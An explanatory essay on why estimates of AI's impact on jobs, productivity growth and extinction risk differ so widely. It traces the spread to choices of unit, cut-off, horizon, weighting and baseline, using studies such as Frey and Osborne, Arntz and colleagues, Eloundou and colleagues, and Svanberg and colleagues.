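# How Definitions Drive the Spread in Estimates of AI's Impact

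## What do estimates of AI's impact measure, and how far apart are they?

Economists, banks, consultancies and forecasting groups publish estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, economic growth and human survival. These estimates differ widely. Forecasts of the number of jobs that automation will destroy range from under two million to two billion. Estimates of how much AI will add to yearly productivity growth differ nearly twentyfold. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin, at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent.

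Some of the spread in estimates comes from disagreement about the technology. A good deal of it comes from authors choosing different things to count, cut-offs, dates and baselines before they forecast anything.

### A chart of automation forecasts

MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) was an early attempt to compare the job forecasts, in a chart of eighteen rows. Its forecasts of jobs lost to automation ranged from the research firm Gartner's 1.8 million worldwide by 2020 to the futurist Thomas Frey's 2 billion by 2030, about 1,100 times as many.

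The rows measure different things, though. Some cover the whole world, one covers a sample of fifteen countries, and others cover only the United States or only Britain. The end years run from 2016 to 2035, and two rows give no end year. The Bank of England appears twice, with 80 million American jobs and 15 million British ones, and the fivefold gap roughly matches the difference in size between the two workforces. Gartner's figure is for jobs lost, while the row for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gives 13,594,320 jobs in the United States that machines could technically do. That figure is less precise than it looks. The magazine's editors calculated it themselves, apparently by multiplying the OECD's share of automatable jobs, 9 per cent, by a workforce of about 151 million.

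The chart also has separate columns for jobs destroyed and jobs created. Forrester, a market research firm, expected the United States to lose 24.7 million jobs by 2027 and gain 14.9 million, so the same forecast can be reported as a gross loss of 24.7 million or a net loss of 9.8 million. Nextgov's *Predictions for What Robots Will Do to the U.S. Workforce* (2017) gives 7 per cent of US jobs in the heading for Forrester's study and 17 per cent in the text below.

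The range is narrower among estimates for the same place and year. For the world by 2030, the chart lists Frey's estimate of 2 billion jobs lost, which is two and a half to five times the 400 to 800 million from the consultancy McKinsey. For the United States by 2025, it lists 24.2 million from Forrester, about seven times the 3.4 million from the website ScienceAlert. These gaps are still large, but they are far smaller than 1,100 times. The editors concluded that nobody knows how many jobs will be lost. That may well be right, but the chart is weak evidence for it because it mixes estimates for different places and years.

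The chart omits a famous estimate from a 2013 Oxford study, which put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation. The researchers asked the magazine to remove it because their study gives neither a job-loss figure nor a timescale. Even so, MIT Technology Review's editors attached a timescale of the next few decades to the estimate, and the business news site Quartz gave the dates as 2025 to 2035.

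### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Most newer job studies start from tasks, the activities that make up a job, such as drafting a contract. An occupation is a category of jobs, such as paralegal, and is made up of many tasks. US researchers usually take both from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs.

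Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. If a paralegal divides the week equally among ten tasks and AI could halve the time on six of them, the job is 60 per cent exposed. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) instead defines exposure as the share of working time that current AI could save, which makes the same job 30 per cent exposed.

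Neither number is a forecast that 60 or 30 per cent of paralegals will lose their jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want a human, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may bring in so much extra work that employment grows. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), adds that exposure measures gauge whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast anyone adopts it. The review also found few studies that try to count the jobs AI might create.

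People still treat exposure to AI as job loss, usually when they turn a study into a headline. *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies by the advocacy group TechEquity, describes how this happens. Researchers break a job into tasks, an AI model or a non-expert judges which tasks AI could do, and the workers who do those tasks are then described as "at risk". The review classifies 13 of the studies as pointing to significant displacement, 13 as unclear on the matter, and two as expecting new jobs to make up for the losses.

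### Six headline figures

Estimates of growth and extinction also differ in what they measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects growth estimates that refer to different kinds of productivity. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and is the usual measure of what technology contributes. Labour productivity is output per unit of labour alone, so it also rises when firms buy more equipment.

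For extinction, Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) debated long-run risks for several months. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question on a similar subject. Both sources give the median, or middle, answer. The AI researchers' median was 5 per cent, but their mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high answers.

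| Field | Headline figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 47% (Oxford study, 2013) | US jobs at high risk of automation, with no fixed date |
| Jobs | Up to 9% (Goldman Sachs, 2026) | Workers displaced during "the AI transition", if AI raises productivity by 15% |
| Growth | 0.07 points a year (Daron Acemoglu, in Karger and colleagues) | Addition to TFP growth from near-term adoption of AI |
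| Growth | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year (OECD, in Karger and colleagues) | Addition to labour productivity growth over ten years, in highly exposed countries |
| Extinction | 0.38% (superforecasters, in Hadshar) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100 |
| Extinction | 5% (AI researchers, in Kauk) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no end date |

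In each of the three fields, the two lines measure different things. The AI researchers' 5 per cent, for example, includes futures in which billions of people are alive but no longer in charge of anything, and it has no time limit.

### The target quantity

In statistics, the estimand, or target quantity, is what an analysis is meant to estimate. In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), the social scientists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart argue that researchers take great care over how they estimate but too little over saying what they are estimating. They argue that researchers should state the target precisely, in terms that make sense outside any statistical model.

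The target of an estimate of AI's impact has six parts. The unit is what the author counts: tasks, occupations, workers, points of growth or deaths. The threshold is the cut-off above which a case counts, such as halving the time a task takes or killing a tenth of humanity. The horizon is the period or end date. The baseline is what the author compares the effect with, such as today's employment, or employment in 2035 if AI had not advanced. The conditions are what the author assumes will happen first, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. A forecast that makes such an assumption is conditional, and one that makes none is unconditional. The form of the answer may be a single number, a range, a ceiling, a percentage or odds.

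The headline about the Goldman Sachs figure leaves out much of this information. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a note by the bank's economist Joseph Briggs. The unit is workers. The threshold is that a worker is "displaced", but in June Briggs had described the 9 per cent as people who would be "reallocated to new positions", so somebody who soon finds another job presumably still counts. The October wording gives the horizon only as "the AI transition", while in June Briggs had spoken of 15 million workers over a decade. The baseline seems to be the jobs these people would otherwise have kept, since Briggs gives a separate figure, another 3 per cent, for the effect of slower hiring. The condition is that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. The form is a ceiling, "up to".

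The full estimate is roughly that if AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent, up to 9 per cent of US workers, some 15 million people, will have to leave their present jobs because of it over about a decade, including those who find new ones. This version is less dramatic than the headline and easier to compare with other estimates. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, gave 6 to 7 per cent on the same productivity assumption, within a range of 3 to 14. Lichtenberg treats the move to 9 as an increase. It probably is one, since Briggs said "about 9%" in June, but comparing "up to 9" with "6 to 7" sets a ceiling against a central estimate.

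### Why two estimates differ

Two people can publish different numbers because they estimate different things, measure the same thing differently, or hold different beliefs about the world. Readers often can't tell which from the numbers alone.

Consider two extinction figures that Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 per cent and named no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These sound like two people twenty points apart. Yet one person could give both answers, even with a three-year horizon for each. Suppose she thinks it 60 per cent likely that nobody regulates or slows AI, and puts the risk at 70 per cent in that case and 20 per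 cent otherwise. Her unconditional risk is

$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 50\%.$$

Whether Irving and Williams really disagree is therefore something their two numbers cannot settle.

Differences of measurement are easiest to see when researchers measure the same thing in several ways. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) estimates how exposure to AI has affected employment, labour-force participation and wages, using ten measures of exposure in turn. Each occupation's true exposure is the same every time, and the measures differ only in which group's usage data represent the workforce. The estimated effects on participation and wages still differ by clearly more than sampling noise can explain, and the estimated effects on employment very nearly do.

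Choices about measurement can be hard to tell apart from choices about definition. Mouchel and colleagues built a new exposure index and compared it with the standard one from 2023. The largest difference came from how much credit each index gives to tasks that AI could speed up only with software that nobody has built yet, and had little to do with what AI can do. As they point out, no data can settle how much credit to give, so the choice is part of defining exposure, even though it looks like a technical setting.

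When everyone interprets a question the same way, the remaining differences in their answers are differences of belief. The survey that Kauk reports comes close to this. All 1,321 researchers saw the same wording, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. It is hard to attribute that spread to definitions alone, although the question has no end date, so one respondent may have been thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years.

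### Ratios and percentage points

The size of a gap also depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The second estimate is about eight times the first and 2.6 percentage points higher.

Measuring a gap in percentage points rather than as a ratio can change a finding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war "in percentage point terms". A commenter below the announcement gives the median forecasts for extinction by nuclear war as 0.55 per cent for the experts and 0.074 per cent for the superforecasters. The experts' median is about seven times higher, almost the same ratio as for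 AI, but the difference is less than half a percentage point. So for extinction, the disagreement about AI stands out mostly when it is measured in percentage points.

Percentage points are the right measure for weighing a risk against a cost, because expected harm rises in proportion to probability. With eight billion people alive, 2.6 points amount to about 210 million expected deaths and half a point to about 40 million. Ratios are better for comparing small probabilities, where every gap in points looks tiny, and they track how much evidence it would take to move one person to the other's view. But ratios fail at both ends of the scale. No ratio exists when one of the answers is zero, as some of the AI researchers' answers were. At the upper end, the gap between 50 and 99 per cent is only twofold, although the chance of survival falls from one in two to one in a hundred. Odds, the chance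 that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, handle the upper end better, because they rise from 1 to 99 in the same example.

For growth estimates, the gap in percentage points matters because it compounds. Acemoglu's estimate of an extra 0.07 points a year would leave productivity 0.7 per cent higher after a decade, while an extra 1.3 points, the top of another range that Karger and colleagues cite for TFP, would leave it nearly 14 per cent higher. Doubling Acemoglu's estimate to 0.14 points would halve the ratio between the two, but would raise productivity by only about another 0.7 per cent over the decade.

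Each of the following sections ends with the factor by which the choice it discusses changed a figure, so that effects on jobs, growth and probabilities can be compared. A large factor can still mean a small change in percentage points. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI is 3,800 times higher by 2100 than by 2030, but the increase is less than 0.4 percentage points.

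## Does it matter whether tasks or occupations are counted?

Estimates based on tasks and on occupations can differ about fivefold, as the best-known dispute in this field shows. The 2013 Oxford study judged whole occupations and got 47 per cent. Three years later, a team in Germany started from the same expert judgements and used the same cut-off, but looked at what individual workers do, and got 9 per cent. The change of unit is the usual explanation for the gap, but it probably accounts for only part of it.

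### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which occupations machines could take over entirely. They started with 70 occupations they felt confident about. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions and judged whether the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do the work, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if the answer was yes for all of its tasks and 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, list 37 occupations with a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants. The 33 with a 0 include surgeons, plumbers and waiters.

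To cover the remaining occupations, Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. They gave it nine O\*NET ratings for each occupation, chosen because they reflect things that machines found hard. Three concern dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concern originality and the fine arts, and four concern dealing with people, such as negotiation. From the 70 examples the classifier learned a function that turns an occupation's nine ratings into a score, *f*, with similar ratings giving similar scores. A standard formula then converts the score into a probability:

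$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 per cent.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it assigned the first a higher probability about 89 per cent of the time. They then calculated probabilities for 702 occupations, which covered 97 per cent of US employment.

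Finally, Frey and Osborne grouped occupations by risk and added up the workers in each group. They called a probability above 70 per cent high risk and one below 30 per cent low risk. These thresholds refer to the probability that machines could do the whole occupation, not to the share of its tasks that they could do. In 2010, 47 per cent of US workers were in high-risk occupations, 19 per cent in medium-risk ones and 33 per cent in low-risk ones. The 47 per cent includes everyone in a high-risk occupation and nobody in any other.

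The cut-off is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at high risk and got 64 per cent with a cut-off of 50 per cent, 48 per cent with a cut-off of 70 per cent and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 90 per cent. Newer estimates for language models are just as sensitive. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) puts 80 per cent of US workers above one cut-off and 19 per cent above another.

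### From occupations to individual workers

Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their method ignored differences between people in the same occupation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) tried to account for these differences in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which people report what they do at work.

Arntz and colleagues first gave each American in the survey the probability that Frey and Osborne had calculated for that person's occupation. The survey data record only broad groups of occupations, so several probabilities could apply to the same person. They kept all the candidates and ran a regression to estimate how the probability varies with people's tasks and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the candidates closest to the regression's prediction for each person, ran the regression again, and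 repeated this until the weights settled. Finally, they used the estimated relationship to predict probabilities for workers in 20 other countries.

With the same 70 per cent cut-off, 9 per cent of US workers were at high risk. The average for all 21 countries was also 9 per cent, and the national figures ran from 6 per cent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Brzeski and Burk had earlier estimated 59 per cent for Germany by applying Frey and Osborne's probabilities directly to German occupations.

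Arntz and colleagues attribute the lower figures to tasks that are hard to automate within supposedly high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks work without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent work that way.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, also estimated the risk for individual jobs, but with more detailed occupational categories and with task measures closer to Frey and Osborne's. They estimated the relationship between tasks and automation risk from the Canadian part of the survey, which has finer occupation codes, and applied it to other countries (Quintini 2019). *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey 2018) reports that across 32 countries, 14 per cent of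 jobs had a probability of automation above 70 per cent, and another 32 per cent had a probability between 50 and 70 per cent. The high-risk share ran from 6 per cent in Norway to 33 per cent in Slovakia. Comparing the 14 per cent with the 47 per cent for the United States therefore mixes a difference in the countries covered with a difference in method.

The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) gave the headline result as one in seven jobs that "may be lost to automation", although the result was the share of jobs with a high probability of being automatable.

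### An occupation with 100 workers

Made-up numbers show what the change of unit does by itself. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Machines could do 90 per cent of the tasks of 40 of them, and 60 per cent of the tasks of the other 60. The average for the occupation is

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 60\% = 72\%.$$

With a cut-off of 70 per cent, counting by occupation includes all 100 workers because their average meets the cut-off, while counting by worker includes only the 40 who meet it individually.

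| Cut-off | Workers counted, by occupation | Workers counted, by worker |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 100 | 40 |
| 75% | 0 | 40 |

Counting by worker does not always give the lower figure. With a cut-off of 55 per cent, the two methods agree. With a cut-off of 75 per cent, counting by worker still includes 40 people, while counting by occupation includes none, because the occupation count falls from all of the workers to zero once the cut-off passes 72 per cent.

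Researchers can also count the tasks themselves, without a cut-off. If all tasks take equally long and everyone works the same hours, machines could do 72 per cent of the occupation's work. Four people could therefore report 0, 40, 72 and 100 per cent for this occupation while agreeing about what machines can do.

### How much of the gap comes from the unit?

In the example, the workers' scores are more spread out than the occupation's average, because averaging can only pull scores together. The same is true whenever an occupation's score is the average of its workers' scores, whether those scores are shares of tasks, as here, or probabilities, as in Frey and Osborne. So if averaging had produced the 47 per cent, the worker-level estimates should have been more spread out than Frey and Osborne's. But Arntz and colleagues found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near zero and 100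 per cent, while the worker-level ones lie closer to the middle, so averaging alone cannot explain the 47 per cent.

Coelli and Borland think the survey data were too coarse. The data divide workers into only 39 broad groups and cover a fixed list of tasks, so a regression may fail to separate occupations that differ. If one group contains two equally large occupations, one with a 95 per cent probability of automation and the other with 5 per cent, and workers in both give similar survey answers, the regression will predict about 50 per cent for all of them. The high-risk share then falls from half of the group to zero, even if everyone within each occupation does the same work.

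The method was also unlikely to show that jobs are harder to automate on average than Frey and Osborne estimated, because it fitted a regression to their figures, and a regression's predictions have roughly the same average as the figures it is fitted to. But the number of predictions above 70 per cent can change a great deal. This seems to have happened in Nedelkoska and Quintini's results, where only 14 per cent of jobs are above the cut-off but the median job has a 48 per cent probability of automation, as Osborne and Frey point out.

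Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, made a more direct comparison for the United States and found that, other things equal, allowing for different tasks within occupations reduced the high-risk share from 38 per cent to 9 per cent. The think tank Policy Network suggests that workers specialise in niches of their profession that machines cannot fill. The comparison implies that nine of the 38 percentage points between 47 and 9 per cent came from something else, presumably the different data. The unit counted explains at most the other 29 points, since Coelli and Borland's objection applies to them too.

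A low figure has some independent support. Dengler and Matthes, cited by Arntz and colleagues, used a different method and put 15 per cent of German jobs at risk, close to Arntz and colleagues' 12 per cent. So coarse data may explain much of the gap without making the worker-level estimates wrong.

### The case for each unit

The argument for counting workers is that people with the same job title can do quite different things. An accountant who spends the week advising clients is less exposed than one who spends it checking entries, but averaging across the occupation gives both the same score. Osborne and Frey accept this in principle but doubt that it matters much. They argue that a taxi driver's job is essentially the same everywhere, and they find it hard to believe that differences between truck drivers, or between workers in any other occupation, could lower the estimate from 47 per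 cent to 14.

They also argue that firms redesign work to suit new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. Such redesign is a serious problem for estimates from worker surveys, because people can report only how their work is organised now. Nearly all retail salespeople deal with customers or colleagues in person, but online shops sell many of the same goods without any in-person contact. But some customers are paying for that contact, and a redesign that removed it would remove part of the product. A survey of current tasks cannot show whether the contact in a given job is part of the product or only part of how the work is now organised.

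Osborne and Frey also object to the regression that Arntz and colleagues used, which included sex, education and income as well as tasks. They ask why a female taxi driver with a doctorate should be less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven for decades. Arntz and colleagues say that most of their variables describe tasks, and education or pay may partly reflect differences in tasks that the survey missed. Still, sex, education and income are a poor guide to what a machine can do. Nedelkoska and Quintini left demographic variables out, which may be why their figure is somewhat higher, but it is still far below 47 per cent.

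All three estimates depend on the same 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland find several of these hard to defend. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O\*NET tasks include interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The experts were also told to assume that data were available, which excluded the work of gathering information, a real part of many jobs. Of the 13 skilled non-routine occupations they labelled automatable, 12 have average or above-average ratings for gathering information. Osborne and Frey reply to critics that their classifier predicts the experts' labels better than the OECD study's model does. That is a good reason to prefer it as a summary of the experts' opinions, but not evidence that the experts were right.

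Employment figures provide a weak outside check on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Coelli and Borland found that between 2013 and 2018 employment grew by about 7 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 11 per cent in the others. Personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, nearly doubled in number. After Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation was routine and whether it was manual, the probabilities did little more to explain which occupations grew. These results give little reason to treat the probabilities as a guide to job losses, though they do not refute the 47 per cent figure, which was never a forecast.

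Whatever unit one prefers, the 47 per cent is also based on old labels, which reflect the technology that experts had in mind in 2013. Frey and Osborne found the highest risk in low-paid occupations, but in the newer exposure studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, exposure to AI is higher in well-paid ones.

Counting workers is the better way to estimate whose present work machines could do, provided the survey is detailed enough. Today's tasks are a poor guide, at either level, to what firms could do after reorganising, so an estimate of that has to include some account of how the work would change.

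### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

Newer studies often avoid the dispute by reporting shares of tasks, but these do not convert directly into shares of jobs. According to Quartz, McKinsey estimated in 2017 that machines could do about 50 per cent of work activities, but every activity in less than 5 per cent of jobs. Both figures can be true, because automatable activities are spread across almost all jobs and few jobs consist of nothing else. AI researchers seem to see a similar difference, since they expect machines to be capable of every task decades before they can take over every occupation.

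The number of jobs after automation depends on at least two things besides the share of tasks. Let *s* be the share of working time that machines take over, and let *g* be the factor by which output grows, for instance because lower prices attract more customers. If firms can freely regroup the remaining tasks into full-time jobs, then

$$\text{jobs after} = \text{jobs before} \times (1 - s) \times g.$$

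In the occupation with 100 workers, *s* is 72 per cent. If output stays the same, 28 people can do the remaining work, and 72 jobs are lost. If output grows to about 3.6 times its original level, all 100 jobs remain, and if it grows more than that, employment rises.

The assumption about regrouping often fails. Suppose each of the 100 workers runs a different rural post office, and each office still needs somebody there for the remaining work. Then no jobs are lost, even if output stays constant, although the staff may have less to do. Quartz calls this the "last mile" of a job, where machines may do 99 per cent of the work reliably but the other 1 per cent still needs a person on the spot.

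Tasks can also depend on one another. A lawyer who has negotiated a deal knows what the client will give up, and uses that knowledge when drafting the contract. If a machine drafts it instead, the lawyer has to pass on that knowledge or check the draft closely. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) separate complex tasks from simple ones by four features, which are how much a task depends on other tasks, how much knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is and how much it depends on context. A task counts as complex if it scores high on at least three. More than 70 per cent of the experiments in their review used simple, well-defined tasks, so the evidence is strongest for the tasks that are easiest to separate from the rest of a job. Productivity gains were about 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, as one would expect if part of the gain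 disappears when a task has to fit into actual work.

Workers can also spend the time they save on other tasks. The same review reports that developers with AI tools in open-source software projects spent more of their time coding and less managing projects. Traditional companies often changed little in how they organised work, even where individuals became more productive. Arntz and colleagues cite research by Spitz-Oener showing a similar effect from earlier computers, where the adjustment came mostly from changes in the tasks within occupations and less from people moving between occupations.

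The effect of AI on people who keep their jobs depends on which tasks remain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that if AI takes over the parts of a job that need less expertise, the remaining work is more specialised and its pay may rise. If AI instead gives more people access to expert skills, more of them can compete for the work and pay may fall. The share of tasks AI affects could be the same in both cases.

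Jobs can still be lost before machines can do all of their tasks. If AI saves each of a firm's ten analysts a fifth of the week, the firm can do without two of them, even though no analyst's job is close to fully automatable. It can also hire fewer people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of junior employees by 13 per cent, while the economic effects in Denmark were below 1 per cent. A count of fully automatable jobs would leave out such losses, and the share of tasks that AI can do would not measure their size.

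With a cut-off of 70 per cent, estimating risk by worker instead of by occupation reduced the share of US jobs at high risk. The share fell by a factor of 5.2 between the original studies, and by a factor of 4.2, or 29 percentage points, in the like-for-like comparison. McKinsey's share of automatable activities is more than ten times its share of fully automatable jobs.

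## When does a job count as affected by AI?

A study that counts tasks or occupations also needs a test for which ones AI affects. Published studies use at least five. The loosest includes any task that AI could speed up, even if the software required hasn't been built yet, and the strictest includes only work that AI has replaced.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, applied the two loosest tests to language models, the AI behind chatbots. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, added a cost test for computer vision, AI that interprets images. In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, measured which tasks people use Claude for. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues collects some early evidence on work that AI has already replaced.

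| A task or job counts if... | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI could halve the time, if necessary with software not yet built | 47% of US tasks | Eloundou and colleagues |
| AI could halve the time by itself | 15% of US tasks | Eloundou and colleagues |
| AI would cost less than the worker | 23% of pay for vision tasks | Svanberg and colleagues |
| People use AI for it at work | 33% of tasks in computing and mathematics | Anthropic |
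| AI has replaced some of the work | 20–50% fall in demand for skills such as writing and translation on freelance platforms | del Rio-Chanona and colleagues |

The rows cover different kinds of work, so subtracting one percentage from another does not show how many tasks pass one test and fail the next.

### The halving test

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and the language model GPT-4 label about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET. The labellers had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model, which handled only text, could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year. They judged whether this model could cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

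They put each task into one of four classes:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model would not halve the time, or the task depends on a lot of human contact, as an in-person demonstration does.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model could halve the time by itself. Examples are translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model might not halve the time by itself, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would. One example is a program that suggests live replies to customer service agents.
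- **E3, exposure through images.** Halving the time would also take a system that can read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this class with E2 in their analysis.

"Easy to imagine" is a weak requirement. The instructions to labellers put negotiating contracts in E2 because each side could write down its point of view and a language model could resolve the dispute. They also mention that many people would have to agree to work this way. Getting that agreement may be harder than writing the software.

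Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 per cent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because they expected real savings to be smaller than estimated and thought labellers would find it easy to interpret. Under this rule, a task that AI makes 40 per cent shorter is not counted as affected.

The next step turns each label into a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for E1} \\ w & \text{for E2 or E3} \\ 0 & \text{for E0} \end{cases}$$

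The weight *w* is the credit that a task gets if AI could speed it up only with additional software or image tools. Eloundou and colleagues report results for weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and use 0.5 for their main results, on the grounds that the extra tools require extra investment. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. If all tasks count equally, then

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{n_1 + w \, n_2}{n},$$

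where *n* is the number of tasks, *n*₁ the number in E1 and *n*₂ the number in E2 or E3.

Interpreters and translators are among the most exposed occupations. Their published scores fit an occupation with 17 tasks, of which 13 are in E1, two in E2 or E3 and two in E0. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, their exposure is

$$\frac{13}{17} = 76\%, \qquad \frac{13 + 0.5 \times 2}{17} = 82\%, \qquad \frac{13 + 2}{17} = 88\%.$$

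The weight hardly changes the translator's exposure, because a chatbot alone can speed up most of a translator's tasks. It matters far more for an occupation that depends on added software. If such an occupation also had 17 tasks, with four in E1, ten in E2 and three in E0, its exposure would be 24, 53 or 82 per cent, depending on the weight.

### How one dataset gives both 80 and 19 per cent

The study's two best-known figures are that 80 per cent of US workers could have at least 10 per cent of their tasks affected, and that 19 per cent could have at least half affected. Both use the same labels and the same weight of 0.5, and differ only in how exposed an occupation has to be before everyone in it counts as affected. Neither figure has a date, because Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would develop or adopt the technology.

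The wording of the 80 per cent figure is also a little misleading, because a score of 10 per cent does not always mean that AI could speed up 10 per cent of the tasks. An occupation with a fifth of its tasks in E2 and the rest in E0 also scores 10 per cent, although the language model alone could not halve the time for any of its tasks.

The weight matters as much as the cut-off. If an occupation counts as affected when at least half of its tasks are exposed, about 3 per cent of workers are in affected occupations with a weight of 0, 19 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and 49 per cent with a weight of 1. Depending on the weight and the cut-off, the same labels can produce headline estimates from 3 to 80 per cent.

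### Tasks worth the cost of automating

A firm has no reason to automate a task if the system costs more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues identified 420 tasks that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would need to be, estimated what such a system would cost over five years, and compared that cost with workers' pay for the task.

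Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6 per cent of a baker's work, so a camera system that took over this task would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. They estimate that a full system would cost about $1.8 million to engineer and $243,000 a year to maintain. Even a bare-bones version, with free data and free computing, would cost $165,000 up front and then $123,000 a year. On these figures, and counting only wages, a firm would need about 55 bakers for the bare-bones version to pay for itself.

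Across US businesses outside farming, 36 per cent of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8 per cent include one that would be worth automating. Vision tasks are only a small part of any job, so they account for just 1.6 per cent of all pay. Those worth automating account for 0.4 per cent, or 23 per cent of the vision total before rounding. A headline about the study could therefore cite 36 per cent of jobs or 0.4 per cent of pay.

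Cost is the main obstacle to automation, more than technical difficulty. According to an article from the think tank Brookings, it is technically feasible to automate 80 per cent of vision tasks.

These estimates use prices from around 2023, and costs change. When Svanberg and colleagues varied one cost assumption at a time, the share of pay for vision tasks that was worth automating rose from 23 per cent to at most 33 per cent. It reached 49 per cent with the bare-bones version, which already treats data and computing as free, so cheaper AI models alone would not raise the share much past half. For that, engineering would have to become cheaper too, or firms would have to share systems.

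Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, also study computer vision but allow firms to automate part of a task. A system's cost rises steeply as its accuracy nears perfection, so it is often cheapest to let AI handle most cases and leave the hard ones to a person. They find that about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for individual firms. This is below the 23 per cent estimate, even though allowing partial automation might be expected to raise the share. The difference presumably comes from a different model of costs, and perhaps from counting only the part of the pay that a firm would save. The share rises sharply if all the firms that do a task use the same system, so estimates of what is worth automating also depend on who pays for the system.

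### Tasks that people use AI for

Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, starts from the 2023 labels and adds records of how people use Claude. A task counts as covered if it is labeled E1, E2 or E3 and appears often enough in work-related use. Tasks that users hand over completely get full weight, and tasks on which Claude only assists get half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each task takes.

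In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude covers 33 per cent. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have no coverage.

The gap between 94 and 33 per cent overstates how much potential is unused. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation, but always as an assistant, coverage would be only 50 per cent. The measure also leaves out work that people do with other companies' AI. The 33 per cent is therefore better read as a floor.

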